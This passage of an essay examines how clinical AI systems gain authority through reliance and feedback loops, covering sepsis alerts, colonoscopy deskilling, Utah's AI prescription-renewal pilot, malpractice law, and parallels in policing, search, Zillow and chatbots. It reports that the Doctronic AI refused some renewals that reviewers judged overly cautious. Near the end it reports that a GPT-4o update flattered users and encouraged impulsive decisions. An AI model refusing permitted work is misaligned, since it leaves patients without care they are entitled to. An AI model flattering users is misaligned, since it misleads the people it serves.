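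Some of those physicians may have distrusted the model, and others may have asked it poor questions, but its better performance was not enough to make them rely on it. The trial tested an old model, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work suggesting that doctors gain more when they have had AI training or when the software is part of a collaborative workflow. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

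Alerts on real wards often meet even more resistance. The high override rates for medication alerts are the best evidence against the premise, because a nurse who closes every flag unread won't respond to an improvement in the model. But clinicians don't always override alerts out of aversion. In the invented hospital, 76% of the flags are false, so a nurse who overrode every false flag and no others would have a 76% override rate without making a mistake.

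### Reliance over months of use

Most of these experiments lasted for one set of cases, whereas a hospital may use a system for years. The best-known evidence from a deployed system concerns TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System for sepsis. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers its use at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Among patients with sepsis, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

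In one observational study, clinicians who had interacted with a sepsis alert before were more likely to respond to later ones, and more likely to confirm them when the patient did have sepsis. Clinicians may have learned the system's value by using it, or those who like such tools may have used it both early and late. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. If use does encourage further use, reliance could rise from one retraining to the next even if the model's measured performance stayed the same.

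Early mistakes can instead make people sceptical of an algorithm and lead them to rely on it too little, as in experiments cited in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026). On a ward, whether a nurse sees mistakes early may be a matter of luck. Suppose the invented hospital's 1,250 yearly flags are spread evenly over 100 nurses, so that each sees about 12, three of them true. About one nurse in four will see at least five false flags before the first true one.

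With so few flags, a nurse could also easily miss a decline. If the share of true flags halved, from 24% to 12%, about one nurse in six would still see three or more true flags that year. If the share stayed the same, about one in six would see one true flag or none and might conclude that the system had got worse. Across the whole hospital, the drop from 300 true flags to 150 would be clear, provided that the hospital could still tell which flags were true.

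Researchers seldom measure how reliance changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that users' behaviour would change with exposure. They propose splitting the effect of assistance at a given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the effect of assistance on someone who has never had it before. The habituation effect is how much earlier exposure changes that effect. Suppose a flag raises the share of correct decisions by 8 percentage points for new users, but by only 3 points for nurses who have had it for a year. The habituation effect is then −5 points. The nurses may have begun to ignore good flags or to accept bad ones, and this figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

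To measure these effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some clinicians to have assistance throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at different times. They assume that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial. A learning system does not stay fixed, so a change in its users' behaviour may be a reaction to a new version.

Many trials switch the advice on for some of a clinician's patients and off for others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the results, because the clinician carries habits formed with the advice into the cases without it. They call the effect of past assistance on later unaided decisions the skilling effect. It can be positive, if clinicians learn from the system, or negative, if their skills decay.

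### Colonoscopy without the AI

The most prominent evidence of a negative effect on doctors' unaided performance comes from four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the software. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

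The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the total number of examinations in the study had also risen, from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result. He doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, though they may have changed their habits.

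Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge further weaknesses. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, arguably the more important finding for patients, didn't change. Budzyń and colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. In one of these letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills, for example by watching each frame less closely and working harder to expose the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

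Two other studies found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
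|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after losing access to AI than before they had it. However, some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they had gained well over a year's practice by then, which could have hidden a decline in their performance.

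Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. But a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also measured unaided examinations while AI remained in use and found no decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates even improved. That study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the system. Overall, the evidence for a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy is weak.

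In the Polish study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A trial that began after AI was introduced would compare this with the unaided rate of 22.4% and show an improvement of 2.9 percentage points. But the AI-assisted rate was 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate of 28.4% before AI was introduced, though this difference was not statistically significant. If the drop in unaided detection was real and due to AI, the system looked better partly because it had lowered the rate it was compared with. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this effect has inflated the benefits reported in earlier randomized trials.

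### What clinicians find out from their patients

Clinicians could correct misplaced reliance if they regularly learned whether the advice had been right. How often they learn this depends on the task. An endoscopist can look at the spot the software marks and later read the pathologist's report, but a clinician who sees a patient recover after a sepsis flag may learn very little about whether the flag was correct.

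Suppose a nurse at the invented hospital wants to know whether its flag is better than chance. Without an early response, 24 in 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis, compared with 5 in 100 patients picked at random. If she waits and a flagged patient develops sepsis, she has some evidence that the flag works, because that result is nearly five times as likely with a working flag as with a random one.

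The more effective the nurse's treatment is, the less she can learn about the flag from her patients' outcomes. Suppose she treats every flagged patient and treatment prevents nine in ten cases of sepsis. Then 97.6 in 100 flagged patients stay well if the flag works, and 99.5 if it is random. A patient who stays well is therefore only very slight evidence against a working flag. A treated patient who develops sepsis anyway is as informative as before, but this happens to only 2 or 3 flagged patients in 100 even if the flag works.

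If clinicians withdraw treatment because of a model's prediction, and withdrawal is always fatal, the patient's death is no evidence about the model's accuracy. But clinicians may see the death as confirming the prediction, and a run of such deaths could raise their trust in a model that is often wrong.

The absence of a flag is also hard to judge. In the invented hospital, the system doesn't flag 8,750 patients, and 200 of them have sepsis. A nurse who assumes that an unflagged patient doesn't have sepsis will be right about 98% of the time, even though the system misses 40% of sepsis cases. The figure is high mostly because sepsis is rare, and a system that never flagged anyone would be right 95% of the time.

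Karraz and Shahin use the term "AI Omission Trust" for the reassurance clinicians take when a system raises no flag, and they expect it to grow as clinicians come to trust the system more. They also point out that when the absence of a flag contributes to a missed diagnosis, the incident report records a clinician's oversight and may not mention the AI. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on how common this is. If they are right, a nurse could rely too little on the system's flags because she sees the false ones, yet rely too much on the absence of a flag because she rarely hears of the cases the system missed.

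When clinicians have no outcomes to go by, they may judge a system by how its reasoning looks. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians assessed answers to 315 cases, mostly drawn from exams and textbooks. The physicians preferred the reasoning of a model that visibly used tools, such as literature searches, in 84% of cases, and ranked its answers first more often than those of the same model without tools. They also ranked some of its wrong answers first. The physicians were only stating their willingness to adopt the advice, and may act differently with patients.

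Clinicians may also take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Guo and colleagues' ophthalmologists became more confident when the model agreed with them. That is reasonable if the model reached its answer independently, but a language model has often been given the clinician's opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 configurations of language models 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. They told the models to do their own analysis, but the share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% without the clinician's reasoning to 93.5% with it.

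When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. A doctor who shares a mistaken theory may therefore get it back as an apparent second opinion and trust the model more as a result. The newer reasoning models were generally less susceptible. Lopez and colleagues also tried prompts that described the clinician as uncertain in three models, and these prompts recovered the lost accuracy in all three.

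## How institutions grant a system formal authority

A nurse may see only a dozen of a system's flags in a year, while a hospital committee or a regulator sees figures covering all of them. Institutions can therefore respond to measured performance more consistently than clinicians do, as the other half of the third premise requires. But the figures often come from the people who run the system, and each grant of authority changes how later figures should be interpreted.

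### From a score to a rule

The hypothetical hospital could give its sepsis flag more authority through several small decisions. First, it adds the flag to its sepsis protocol, so the flag's 10% threshold determines who gets treated. Next, the software team sets the system to add an order for blood tests to the chart automatically when a patient reaches the threshold. The hospital then asks anyone who cancels the order to give a reason.

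The last of these changes alters both the nurses' work and the evidence about the system. Suppose nurses disagree with 40 in 100 flags and used to override all 40. Cancelling an order now takes longer than drawing the blood, so they let half of those orders stand. The override rate falls from 40% to 20%, and the committee may conclude that nurses have come to accept the system, even though they still disagree with 40% of its flags.

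Hospitals then adjust their staffing to the system. If a sepsis nurse used to spend six minutes on each of the 10,000 admissions, checking only the 1,250 flagged patients cuts the work from 1,000 hours a year to 125. The hospital reassigns the other 875 hours. This may be a good use of money, but the nurse no longer visits the 200 patients with sepsis whom the system misses, and the hospital can't withdraw the flag without restoring those hours. Mount Sinai's delirium team similarly reorganized its work around its model.

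Finally, the hospital stops reviewing every decision and checks a sample. Utah has written this step into a contract, with numbers.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In January 2026, Utah announced a partnership with the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions using AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. Doctronic runs the system, a chatbot that verifies a patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and decides whether to renew. It handles about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled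 substance.

State law reserves decisions about prescription renewals for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of AI Policy can temporarily suspend such rules for one company, and it did so for Doctronic in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025. The agreement required physicians to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy, review every decision after it was made for the next 1,000 patients, and then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

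Utah has since used the same design for a harder task. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing from pre-approved treatments.

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription first | 250 patients | 100 patients |
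| Physician reviews each one afterwards | 1,000 patients | 500 patients |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10%, monthly | A sample, weekly |

Nolla's numbers are smaller even though its system makes an initial treatment decision. The office's stated rule is to require more evidence for higher risks, and a cream for mild acne can do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, also provides for training the AI on clinical outcomes. If the company does this, the AI will be a learning system, and its training data will include the outcomes of patients whose prescriptions it renewed.

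### Who judges the results

Doctronic's own physicians review the AI's decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. Either the first or the second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and reviewers considered 31% of these refusals overly cautious.

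The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate, which went from 91% to 97%. If a second physician had also reviewed the renewals the first had approved and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the AI's renewals. The agreement rate for the same system and reviewers could therefore be 83%, 91% or 97%, depending on how the company counts.

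A better comparison is how often physicians disagree with one another. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate next to a measured human baseline. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with Doctronic's system as often as with each other. This is evidence that the AI's decisions resemble ordinary practice, but it can't reveal errors that the AI and the physicians share. Both can make the same mistakes because the physicians judge each renewal on the information the AI has gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a fainting spell and the AI doesn't ask about it, both will probably approve the renewal. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and the slides list stronger record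 requirements among the pilot's improvements.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in June that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently. The reviews may also be too few to detect rare harms. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, 250 reviewed renewals would have a 78% chance of including no such case, and 1,250 would have a 29% chance. At that rate, about ten of 10,000 renewals in a month would be harmful, and a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

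Advancement also depends on benchmarks. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before its supervision becomes lighter. Doctronic's agreement lists the rates the company must track in the first phase, including agreement with physicians and the share of requests the AI approves. It gives no figure for any of them, so readers can't tell what result would keep the system in the first phase.

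The first results also may not describe the system that will act alone. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious refusals. The AI refused about 28 of every 100 requests. Reviewers thought 9 of those should have been approved and 19 should not. Unless the company can tell the two groups apart, a more lenient version will also approve some of the 19. The state's slides describe the original caution as a good thing.

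### What has happened since

Utah's medical board learned of the pilot only after it launched. In April, eleven of the board's fourteen members signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement and that patients who go without one may stay on poor treatment for years. The state refused a day later, saying that a physician still approved every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

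That reply defends the first phase, but much of the criticism concerns the later ones. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that staged designs replace continuous human review with occasional review. Critics also asked who else would notice a mistake, since a patient's usual prescriber might not know about a renewal without searching for it (Drug Topics, 2026). Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor. Perrone also quoted the physician Eric Bressman, who said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human.

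The office tightened the pilot. It now requires 250 prescriptions in each medication group before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. It also removed two drugs, set up a working group with the medical board and began an independent evaluation. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) had criticized the lack of a plan for such an evaluation. Seven months after the launch, the system was still in the first phase. The pilot's initial term ended in October 2026, and the office has to decide whether to extend it.

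Good measured results did not automatically give the system more authority, and a regulator under criticism asked for more evidence first. Utah's plan is weaker in the order in which it gathers evidence. About three months in, Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were scheduled for later phases. By then the AI will be issuing renewals itself, and the state will have fewer physician-approved renewals to compare them with. Sources also differ on how much checking the second phase involves. The agreement requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare describes a company plan to check 10% of cases.

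The state intends to present the pilot's data to legislators, who may base a law on it if the pilot goes well. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, described his department as one that redraws professional boundaries all the time. The slides for the medical board list possible permanent arrangements, one of which would give AI systems a form of physician licensure, with a "digital residency" monitored by the state. They also mention about 40 new pilot proposals.

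### An eye-screening system that acts without a reader

In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and recommends whether a primary care office should refer the patient to an eye specialist. Because no clinician has to interpret the images, the system started at the top of the scale of authority rather than rising there as reviewers gradually stopped checking its results.

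Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported the evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They locked the system before the trial and enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialist photographers took a second, more detailed set of images, which an outside reading centre graded without seeing the system's output. The system detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it, above the preset minimums of 85% and 82.5%.

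Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, so he had a stake in the trial's outcome. But the trial's judges had better information than the system and did not know its answers, and everyone knew in advance what would count as failure. Utah's reviewers have seen the same information as the AI, along with its decision. Part of the difference comes from the task, because no single test can show whether a prescription should continue in the way a photograph can show whether a retina is damaged. Utah could still track patients' hospital admissions, abnormal laboratory results and missed doses, and compare them with those of patients whose doctors handled the renewals.

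The system's authority is based on evidence of how well one version detects one disease. The system misses about one case in eight, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people lost their sight.

### How malpractice law could make a system compulsory

Utah's pilot is voluntary for patients and doctors. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that courts could eventually impose a much stronger kind of authority without a decision by any legislature or hospital committee.

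Under malpractice law, a doctor must give the care expected of a competent doctor, and that standard changes as tools improve. A doctor who diagnosed a fracture today without an X-ray would be hard to defend. Some argue that once enough evidence shows that a system makes a diagnosis better than doctors do, failing to use it will count as negligence too.

The next premise is that a doctor who uses the system takes a greater legal risk by overruling a correct diagnosis than by following a wrong one. The patient's lawyer can use the system's correct answer, recorded in the chart, against a doctor who overruled it, while a doctor who followed a wrong answer can say in her defense that she relied on the best available tool. Experiments with mock jurors support this premise. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues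 found that jurors sided more often against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if AI had detected it than if AI had also missed it.

This pressure could also prevent overrides that help patients. Suppose a doctor and a system disagree about 100 patients, and the system is right about 60 of them. In 30 of the 100 cases, the doctor has noticed something missing from the data, like the dialysis catheter that the Nevada nurse saw, and she is right in 20 of those. Always deferring to the system produces 40 errors, always overriding it produces 60, and overriding it only in those 30 cases produces 30. But 10 of those 30 errors are cases where she overrode the system when it was right. These are the easiest errors to sue over, so a cautious doctor may defer every time.

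Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to stop paying for a second judgement that doctors rarely dare to act on. Developers will then have few independent human judgements for training and checking later systems. Doctors may also lose the skill to make such judgements, although the evidence for this from colonoscopy is weak.

The second premise is the most doubtful as a description of current law. American courts have traditionally judged doctors largely by what other doctors do. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) therefore concluded in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the law encouraged doctors to use AI to confirm standard care, since a doctor who departs from it on a machine's advice takes on the legal risk. On this view, malpractice law slows the adoption of a better system until most doctors use it.

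But custom is not an absolute defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few owners supplied them. In 2024, the American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law influence judges, approved a medical malpractice restatement that gives less weight to custom and more to competent care. A court applying it could reach Froomkin and colleagues' conclusion, but would need convincing evidence that the machine was better.

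There is little case law so far. Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't decided whether a company like Doctronic bears a prescribing doctor's responsibility, mostly because no one has brought them the question. Utah's agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and the office requires companies to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover that includes AI. The European Union has gone further on makers' liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

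The final premise, about the loss of independent judgements, holds better for some kinds of label than for others. A pathologist can examine a biopsy regardless of what a machine predicted, and a reading centre could grade a random sample of IDx-DR's patients at any time. The premise is strongest where the label is a clinician's opinion, or where treatment based on the machine's diagnosis changes the outcome.

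Froomkin and colleagues propose changing the standard of care so that physicians must participate meaningfully in diagnosis. The effect of this change would depend heavily on what counts as meaningful participation. Every renewal in Utah's pilot carries a licensed physician's name, including those that no physician sees beforehand. The office tells the public that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. But under Doctronic's agreement, the state's licensing division won't enforce several conduct rules against physicians who rely on the AI only as the named prescriber and don't deal with the patient directly. A physician who is only named on a renewal gives the patient someone to sue but adds no independent judgement to the record.

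### The case for earned authority

Human review can also harm patients. Suppose an independent test shows that a system makes 5 errors in 100 decisions and doctors make 8. A hospital that distrusts machines and leaves 10,000 decisions a year to doctors would then have about 300 more errors a year than if it used the system. Letting the system decide but giving doctors a veto may not prevent all of these additional errors. In the randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult a language model did worse than the model alone.

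Automated renewal also has to be compared with the care patients actually receive. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have at least some areas short of primary care physicians. For some people, the alternative to an automated renewal is a gap in treatment. Despite her criticisms, Mello writes in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis rather than outright dismissal. Ordinary renewals have never had to pass a test like the one critics want for the AI, and the physicians in the pilot often disagreed with one another.

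This case is persuasive when the evidence is independent. It supports letting IDx-DR refer patients without a human reader. It does not yet support letting Doctronic's system renew prescriptions alone, because the main evidence before launch was a study of diagnoses and treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included both founders, and the evidence since then is mostly agreement with the company's physicians. The independent evaluation could change that.

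Each step up the scale makes a different claim about the system, so each needs its own evidence.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| To information | The output is accurate for these patients | A silent test against labels the system could not influence |
| To default | Clinicians decide better with the output than without it | A randomized comparison of patients' outcomes |
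| To justified override | The overrides that the rule would discourage are mostly mistakes | Review of a random sample of overrides and acceptances, by people who can't see the system's answer |
| To action without review | The system alone does at least as well as the system with a clinician, and serious errors are rarer than a limit fixed in advance | A trial of the exact version in use, against an independent standard, with independent checks continuing afterwards |

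A high AUC addresses only the first row. For the last row, the number of cases an institution needs depends on its limit for serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 independently checked cases with no serious errors. With 250 such cases, it can rule out only rates above about 1.2%.

Utah could gather much of this evidence during the first phase, when physicians review every renewal anyway. The physicians would have to see the patient's medical record and write down their decision before learning the AI's.

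## The same loop outside medicine

Hospitals have little experience of retraining systems on data that those systems influenced. Other fields have more, and their differences help separate the general features of the loop from those specific to medicine.

| Case | Data | How the system alters them | Source of its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Logged crimes | Officers log crimes where it sends them | The police department's patrol plan |
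| Search and recommendation | Clicks and viewing | People choose from what it shows them first | Habit, and position on the screen |
| House valuation | Listing and sale prices | Sellers and buyers use its estimates as a guide | A free estimate with low published error rates |
| Chatbots | Users' ratings | Users rate the answers it gives them | Users' trust, and the developer's decision to release it |

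### Patrols that find crime where they go

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies programs such as PredPol, which Los Angeles and other US cities have used to decide where to send officers. The paper's model has two districts, one officer and an urn. Each red ball stands for a crime logged in district A, and each black ball for one in district B. Every day, the department draws a ball at random and sends the officer to the matching district. It then returns the ball, adding another of the same colour if the officer discovered a crime there.

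Suppose the log contains 60 crimes from A and 40 from B, although an officer has the same 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to either district. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer spends about 600 in A, finding 60 crimes, and about 400 in B, finding 40. The log now has 120 crimes from A and 80 from B. The department has doubled its data, but A's share is still 60% even though the districts are equal. In practice, the share also varies by chance before it settles. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

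Now suppose the chance is 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer will end up going only to B. If patrols start out equal, they log 55 crimes in B for every 50 in A, so B gets more patrols, which then discover more of its crimes. If the department assigns patrols using only the latest period's records, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% each period. After 24 periods, B gets more than 90% of the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

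The proof establishes where the process ends, but not how soon it gets there. If the department keeps all its records and starts with 50 crimes from each district, the log has to grow to about 7,200 crimes before B's share typically reaches 60%. For districts this similar, a biased starting log could matter more in practice than the runaway effect.

Crimes that residents report also slow the loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives district B 53.6% of the patrols instead of 100%, close to the correct 52.4%. This result assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area.

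Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding a larger share of the crimes discovered in the district that gets more patrols. In the first example, the officer goes to A 60% of the time, so the department drops 60% of the crimes discovered there and 40% of those discovered in B. That leaves 24 new crimes from each district, correctly showing them as equal. They tested the correction with PredPol's method on data from Oakland, California, simulating a year of patrols 300 times. Without the correction, the share of patrols going to the busier district fluctuated wildly between runs. With it, the share stayed around the correct value but was still noisy.

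A hospital could use a similar correction where a model determines who gets tested, as with Mount Sinai's delirium assessments. It would need to know each patient's chance of being assessed, and every patient's chance would have to be above zero, because weighting can't recover results that nobody collected. The correction also assumes that measuring an outcome doesn't change it. It would not help with the ECMO patients, because the hospital recorded their deaths accurately but had partly caused them.

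### Clicks on whatever comes first

Search engines learn from clicks, which depend heavily on the order of the results. According to *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025), eye-tracking and click studies repeatedly show that the top result gets most of the attention and that attention falls rapidly below it. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a search advertising study in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing to a baseline of about 0.023, an increase of 21%.

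So two equally appealing ads, each shown 1,000 times, would get about 28 clicks in the first slot and 23 in the second. A system that ranked ads by raw clicks would rate the first ad higher and keep it on top. The second ad would have to be over 21% more appealing to overtake it.

A search company can measure this bias by randomly changing the order of its results and seeing what people click. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment measuring how far search providers can steer web traffic by rearranging results. A hospital can't randomize treatments as freely, because changing a patient's treatment can do much more harm than swapping two links.

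A Netflix experiment provides the best evidence that improving a system makes people rely on it more. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the 60-day experiment, which involved about 8.6 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements increased both total viewing and the share of viewing that came from recommendations. All the researchers worked for Netflix, but the design is strong because the groups differed only in which version of the system they had.

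This supports the third premise of the argument about authority, at least for film recommendations. The viewers didn't need to see accuracy figures, because they could watch a film and decide whether they liked it.

The experiment also suggests that these loops don't always favour what is already popular. Popular titles generate the most data, so a recommendation system tends to recommend them when it has little information about a viewer's taste. The improved versions needed less data to match people with other titles, and viewing moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. The least popular titles gained almost nothing.

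Aridor and colleagues put the share of Netflix viewing that comes from recommendations at about 80%, but this doesn't measure reliance because it includes titles that people would have found anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates that replacing Netflix's system with one based on popularity would reduce viewing by only 12%, a figure that leaves out people who would have watched something else instead. Clinicians' acceptance rates, like the 80% figure, include choices they would have made without the system.

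### House prices that follow their estimates

The property website Zillow publishes an estimate of the value of most American homes, called the Zestimate, and updates it using listing and sale prices. Nikhil Malik used a theoretical model in 2020 to argue that these estimates could become self-fulfilling. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) describes a loop between the algorithm's confidence and sellers' reliance on it.

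When sellers rely on Zillow's estimate, its errors look smaller, just as a model's errors do when clinicians copy its labels. Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 without an estimate, and Zillow values it at $330,000. If the sale price moves 15% of the way towards the estimate, Zillow records an error of $25,500 instead of $30,000. If it moves 80% of the way, the recorded error is $6,000. Zillow displays a range around each estimate to show its uncertainty, and smaller recorded errors justify a narrower range, which leads sellers to rely on the estimate more.

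Testing on sales that the algorithm hasn't seen, the usual guard against overconfidence, doesn't work here because the sellers in those sales had seen the estimate. In Malik and Manzoor's model, if nobody intervenes, sellers eventually rely on the estimates completely, every house sells for its estimated price, and prices no longer reflect what buyers would otherwise have paid. The algorithm's measured accuracy is then perfect. Of the four cases, this is the closest to the argument that a system can gain more authority than its evidence supports.

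Malik and Manzoor's data support the model's assumptions but not the outcome it predicts. They estimate average reliance at 15%, so a $10,000 increase in an estimate raises the expected sale price by $1,500. After a major update of the algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, yet Zillow's displayed ranges became wider, which would make sense if the earlier ranges had been too narrow. Malik and Manzoor treat this only as anecdotal evidence.

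Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, measured the loop in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. To separate the effect of Zillow's estimates from everything else that affects a house's price, they used sudden changes in the estimates when the company updated its algorithm. A 1% higher estimate led sellers to ask for 0.733% more. For a given asking price, it also raised the sale price by 0.081%.

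Fu and colleagues then simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised their estimates by an average of 20%. Prices jumped, then fell quickly, returning to their original level after about 60 simulated weeks. The error faded because each step passed on only part of it, much as the convergence condition for retraining requires. Errors in individual estimates also partly cancelled out when the algorithm averaged over comparable homes. Real prices behaved similarly after the US declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020. Prices were pushed up in some neighbourhoods and down in others, and the gaps closed within a few months.

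These results conflict less with Malik and Manzoor's model than they seem to. Both papers predict that an error in a particular price will fade. But Fu and colleagues hold reliance constant in their simulation, whereas in Malik and Manzoor's model it grows as the algorithm appears more accurate. Fu and colleagues' findings are good evidence that the housing market corrected errors at its 2019 and 2020 level of reliance, but they can't rule out problems at a much higher level.

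The estimates may also do good while they influence prices. Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market* reports that a study found an overall benefit to the market and less socioeconomic inequality in housing in Pittsburgh. The study, *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, notes that the estimates tend to be more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

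### Chatbots that learn from approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

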